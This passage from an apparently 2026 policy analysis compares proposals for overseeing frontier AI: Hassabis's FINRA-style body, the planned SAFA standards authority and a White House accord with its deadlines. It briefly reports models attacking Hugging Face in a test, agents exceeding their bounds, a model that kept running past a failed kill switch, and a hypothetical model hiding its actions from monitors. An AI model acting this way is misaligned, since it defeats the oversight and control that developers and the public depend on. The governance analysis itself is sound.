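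Developers would help write the first tests, which the body would update perhaps every three months. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train a model to pass them. This partly answers the objection that common standards lock in the wrong tests. The tests could also check whether a model's reasoning stays readable to humans, as Korbak and his colleagues had urged a year earlier.

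The plan's boldest proposal, made in half a sentence, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough. FINRA does nothing similar for brokers. Hassabis did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, on what evidence, or how long it could last.

Hassabis wanted the body to update its benchmarks as models improved. If the testing threshold rises with the leading models, dangerous models could eventually fall below it and no longer be tested. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a newer model overtakes it. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models might have such abilities within 18 months, beyond any government's control. A fixed threshold would keep dangerous models subject to testing, but it would gradually cover the start-ups and universities he wanted to exempt.

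A review before release would also have missed the worst accident of the summer, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Hassabis published his essay about a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack. He listed strong internal cybersecurity among the practices developers should follow, but the body would only have encouraged it.

Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box also endorsed it. The leaders of the main laboratories disagreed about who should have the final say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day. Sam Altman wanted an American-led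 international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The three companies that later planned a standards body together therefore started with three different designs.

### The Treasury's version and the draft order

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the new regulator would be independent and report to the SEC, and that President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

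Much of the plan was vague. Claims Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, noted that nobody had explained which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC has long supervised FINRA, but its powers come from securities laws, and at the time neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Its staff would also have had to learn how to judge the quality of tests for biological risk.

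By late August the White House had two options left, according to The Next Web, which relayed Politico's reporting. One was a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it oversaw. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association runs for American films. Parents can use film ratings to learn what to expect, but a studio can release a film without one. A rating for AI models might help customers choose and would give developers some reason to submit their models, but it would not keep a dangerous model off the market.

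The White House drafted an executive order to set up a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the order stalled. Two accounts, both based on an article that The Information published on 24 September, give different reasons. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in a Chinese summary titled *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

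Weak support inside the administration and public opposition from Huang and Zuckerberg could both be part of the explanation, because officials may have withheld their support after hearing from the two executives. Public opposition is harder to accept as a cause, since the executives' best-known public statements came on 14 and 15 September, when the three companies were already prepared to go ahead without the administration. Zuckerberg's reported phone call to Trump fits the timing better because it came earlier, but it was private, and the two anonymous accounts of it disagree about what he asked for. Weak support inside the administration is the safer explanation, though it leaves open why the support was weak.

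In May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony for a milder order the next afternoon, then called it off after a few last-minute phone calls, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). That order disclaimed any mandatory authority, and the White House released a version of it on 2 June. If a few calls could delay a voluntary order, they could plausibly have stopped one that created a regulator, but that is an inference from a separate case.

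After the draft stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, according to 李. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson similarly told CNN that the AI leaders should meet immediately and work out standards alongside the government, Scripps News reported. If the government waits for consensus, any company that objects, such as Meta, could hold up federal action by continuing to disagree.

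### The three companies' talks

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began their discussions before Amodei's essay of 12 September. People familiar with the talks told CNN that Hassabis's essay had prompted the discussions and that they began before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The alarm of early September therefore did not start the talks, though it may have sped them up.

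The firmest evidence for the plan came on 15 September, when, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. CNN had earlier asked the three companies about the talks, but they either declined to comment or did not reply.

Nearly everything else publicly known about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) comes from anonymous sources in The Information's report of 24 September. They said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The name was still tentative. A news aggregator has since reported that SAFA formally launched, but by early December neither the companies nor a major news organisation appeared to have confirmed this, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

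### What SAFA would do

The working group intended SAFA to focus on specific tests and audits and avoid general ethical principles, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese account of the plan. SAFA would have four main jobs.

- **Testing before release.** SAFA would support tests by outside organisations before a developer releases a model. Common test conditions would let customers and rivals compare the results.
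- **Incident reports.** SAFA would write rules for how developers report failures of safety and security.
- **Past commitments.** SAFA would turn promises that the laboratories have already made voluntarily into specific practices, which an auditor could check.
- **Auditors.** SAFA would decide what qualifications a person or organisation needs to audit a model or a laboratory.

The reporting rules would be hard to write. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. A body that received reports on all of them would probably overlook some that mattered. On 20 September, for example, an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Other developers would want to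 hear about that failure quickly, but they would have less use for a report of an agent that opened the wrong file and did no damage, unless it happened often.

The dispute over how much access OpenAI gives its evaluators shows why commitments need to be specific. A SAFA standard could spell out which records and people an evaluator must be able to reach. People could then judge whether OpenAI met the standard without arguing over what Altman meant by employee-like access. But the companies would still write the rules from their own promises, so they could interpret each promise in whatever way was easiest to meet.

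Certification could help smaller evaluators, because a developer would have less excuse to refuse one that met the standard. It could also shut them out if the requirements suited organisations the founders already use. There are few experienced evaluators, and most depend on the same handful of companies for access to unreleased models.

### The candidates to lead it

Members of the working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, according to 李. For the leading positions they considered:

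- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy until June 2026 and had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre, CAISI, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Some of the others had not been formally approached, and the working group may since have dropped some of them.

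Krishnan, Prabhakar and Rice served administrations of both parties, which could help SAFA survive a change of president. Barnes and Christiano know far more than most people about testing frontier models, but both have a conflict of interest. SAFA would certify METR as an auditor, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, one of SAFA's founders. Either adviser could stay out of particular decisions, but that would be awkward for Christiano because most of SAFA's important decisions would affect OpenAI.

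### What the founders have not settled

The largest open question is whether SAFA will test models itself. If it only writes standards, it can be small and cheap, and outside evaluators will do the testing. With its own testers, it could use secret tests, as Hassabis wanted, and would not have to trust the findings of a developer's auditor. It would also need many skilled staff and a lot of computing power, which its founders would pay for.

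CAISI already does part of this work. Some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models, a reasonable concern given its small budget, and some wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests. The two bodies might divide the work by subject, with CAISI keeping the tests that need classified knowledge and SAFA concentrating on deception, loss of control and other dangers that researchers can study without it. If they do not agree on how to divide the work, developers may have to prepare the same model for two sets of tests, or may choose the more lenient tester.

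The founders have not decided who must join. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The working group did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. But a private body's standards do not bind a company that has not joined. SAFA could download an open-weight model, test it without the developer's permission and publish the results, but it could not make Meta submit an unreleased model, report an accident or delay a launch.

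Leaving Meta out at first would make the standards easier to agree on, but the founders would then face the competitor they worry about in the two-company example, one that skips the tests and takes their customers. How long they would tolerate this might depend on how much their customers valued a tested model.

SAFA's enforcement powers are the least clear part of the plan, and Stan found that nobody had set them out. Members could agree by contract to pay fines, accept suspension or let SAFA publish damaging findings. Expulsion would hurt a member only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership, and expelling a founder that paid a large share of the budget might hurt SAFA more than the founder. Under Hassabis's original plan, a developer whose model failed the tests would eventually have lost access to the American market, which is a much stronger penalty. When the companies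 went ahead without the government, they gave up that penalty, at least for now, and the best protection against an antitrust claim.

### The White House accord

Fladgate reports that OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra prompted Trump and Johnson to call the leaders of the AI companies to the White House. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

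iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, lists the four things each company promised to do:

1. Introduce robust internal controls to monitor what its AI can do.
2. Set up internal teams for this work.
3. Work with independent outside auditors.
4. Create an independent committee to oversee the teams that carry out the controls.

The signatories are also supposed to meet regularly. They could use the meetings to compare audit methods or describe accidents, but the four promises do not require them to. Meta would attend these meetings, while it might not take part in SAFA.

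On 4 October Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Ferguson distrusts AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions, so he is unlikely to encourage the signatories to turn their meetings into an agreement on pace.

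The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the task force's 120-day clock started when it adopted the charter, the period ends in mid-February 2027. The director of national intelligence leads the task force, so its demand is hard for a company to ignore, even with no law behind it. SAFA also plans to write incident-reporting rules, and California already has some, so a developer may soon have three overlapping reporting duties with different definitions of an incident.

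### The deadlines of December and January

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of all six companies and set some. The White House statement, as CNA (2026) reported it, gives two deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
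| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and stop them getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The second item responds to the year's breaches and is the most specific promise in the accord, but by 31 December a company has to announce only a process for introducing the controls. The White House did not say whether all six companies would share one set of minimum standards or each write its own. It said only that the companies "will aim" for the committee meetings. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives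 Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have had little left to do to meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor, because both had already brought in outside evaluators. If those arrangements count, the other four companies have more to do. Nobody has said what would not count. SAFA, which is supposed to certify auditors, will not have certified any by the deadline, so each company will pick its first auditor before there is a common standard for auditors.

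### One company at a time, or all together

Under the accord, the auditor works for the company it examines. Suppose Google's auditor finds that a model has learned to hide its actions from the monitoring software. The auditor tells Google, and Google's board committee makes sure that managers fix the fault. Meta may be training a model by much the same method, but nobody has to warn Meta, and its own auditor may run different tests and find nothing. All six companies could comply with the accord while the same fault remained in the other five companies' models.

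A joint body could require Google to report the fault and pass the warning on, and could make every auditor test for it. Members would also get some assurance that a rival had done the same work, which they need before they can trust each other to delay a launch. Separate checks of each company cannot provide that assurance unless the auditors publish comparable results.

The accord's approach also has advantages. Six companies agreed to it in one day, including two whose chief executives oppose a common regulator. An auditor can concentrate on how one company works, and the company shares its trade secrets only with that auditor. A poor test also misleads only one company instead of all of them.

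The table shows how Hassabis's original proposal and the two that followed compare on four criteria suggested by the nuclear, brokerage and chemical industries.

| | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The body tests models with federal agencies | Standards for outside testers; its own testing undecided | An auditor that each company hires |
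| Sanctions | Eventually, no release in the US market | Nobody has set them out | None |
| Membership | Every developer above a threshold | Three founders; the rest undecided | Six companies, by choice |
| Outside supervision | The US government | None planned | A federal task force without legal powers over the companies |

The accord does best on membership. Its inspections could work well if companies choose demanding auditors, as Anthropic has with METR, but they can also choose undemanding ones. SAFA might inspect more consistently, since an auditor would have to satisfy someone other than its client. Neither scheme has a penalty that a profitable company would fear. The accord is slightly ahead on supervision because officials at least meet the companies and set dates, though they depend on a president who has called warnings about AI a hoax.

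The two schemes would cover more together than either does alone. The accord creates demand from six companies for auditors, and SAFA could define a proper audit. If Meta hired a SAFA-certified auditor, it would be using the common standard without having joined SAFA. The task force could encourage this by asking for certified auditors in a later round of deadlines. There is no public sign that either side has planned such a link.

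### Supporters and critics

Much of the praise for a "FINRA for AI" was for a version that the companies are no longer building. Nadella and Suleyman endorsed Hassabis's proposal when it included federal oversight. In early September, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) backed the administration's plan on the grounds that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rule-making. A year earlier, the same newspaper ran an article calling bodies like FINRA an "administrative state inside the administrative state". SEC oversight gave conservatives who worry about private power some reason to accept such a regulator, but that reason doesn't apply to one that answers to its members.

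The case for starting anyway is that the government may not act for years. A body with staff, working tests and a list of certified auditors would give Congress something to build on. FINRA's predecessor was also voluntary at first. Even without the power to punish, SAFA could settle how to report an accident or measure a dangerous ability, and smaller developers could use its methods for free. Amodei, who wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases, evidently thought a weaker body was worth building in the meantime.

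Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, Stan reported. Other critics fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers, who may have to meet standards they had little part in writing. Hassabis wanted to give such developers seats on the board. It is not known whether SAFA's founders will do the same, but they could answer much of this criticism by saying that they will.

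A person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. Companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a danger by creating a new institution, this person told The Information, according to 李. SAFA's three founders also helped found the Forum, which after three years still lets its members ignore its guidance. If SAFA also lets its members do this at the start, its founders will have to explain why they did not give the Forum more to do instead. They would have a good answer if they signed a contract that let SAFA publish an unfavourable finding about one of them without permission.
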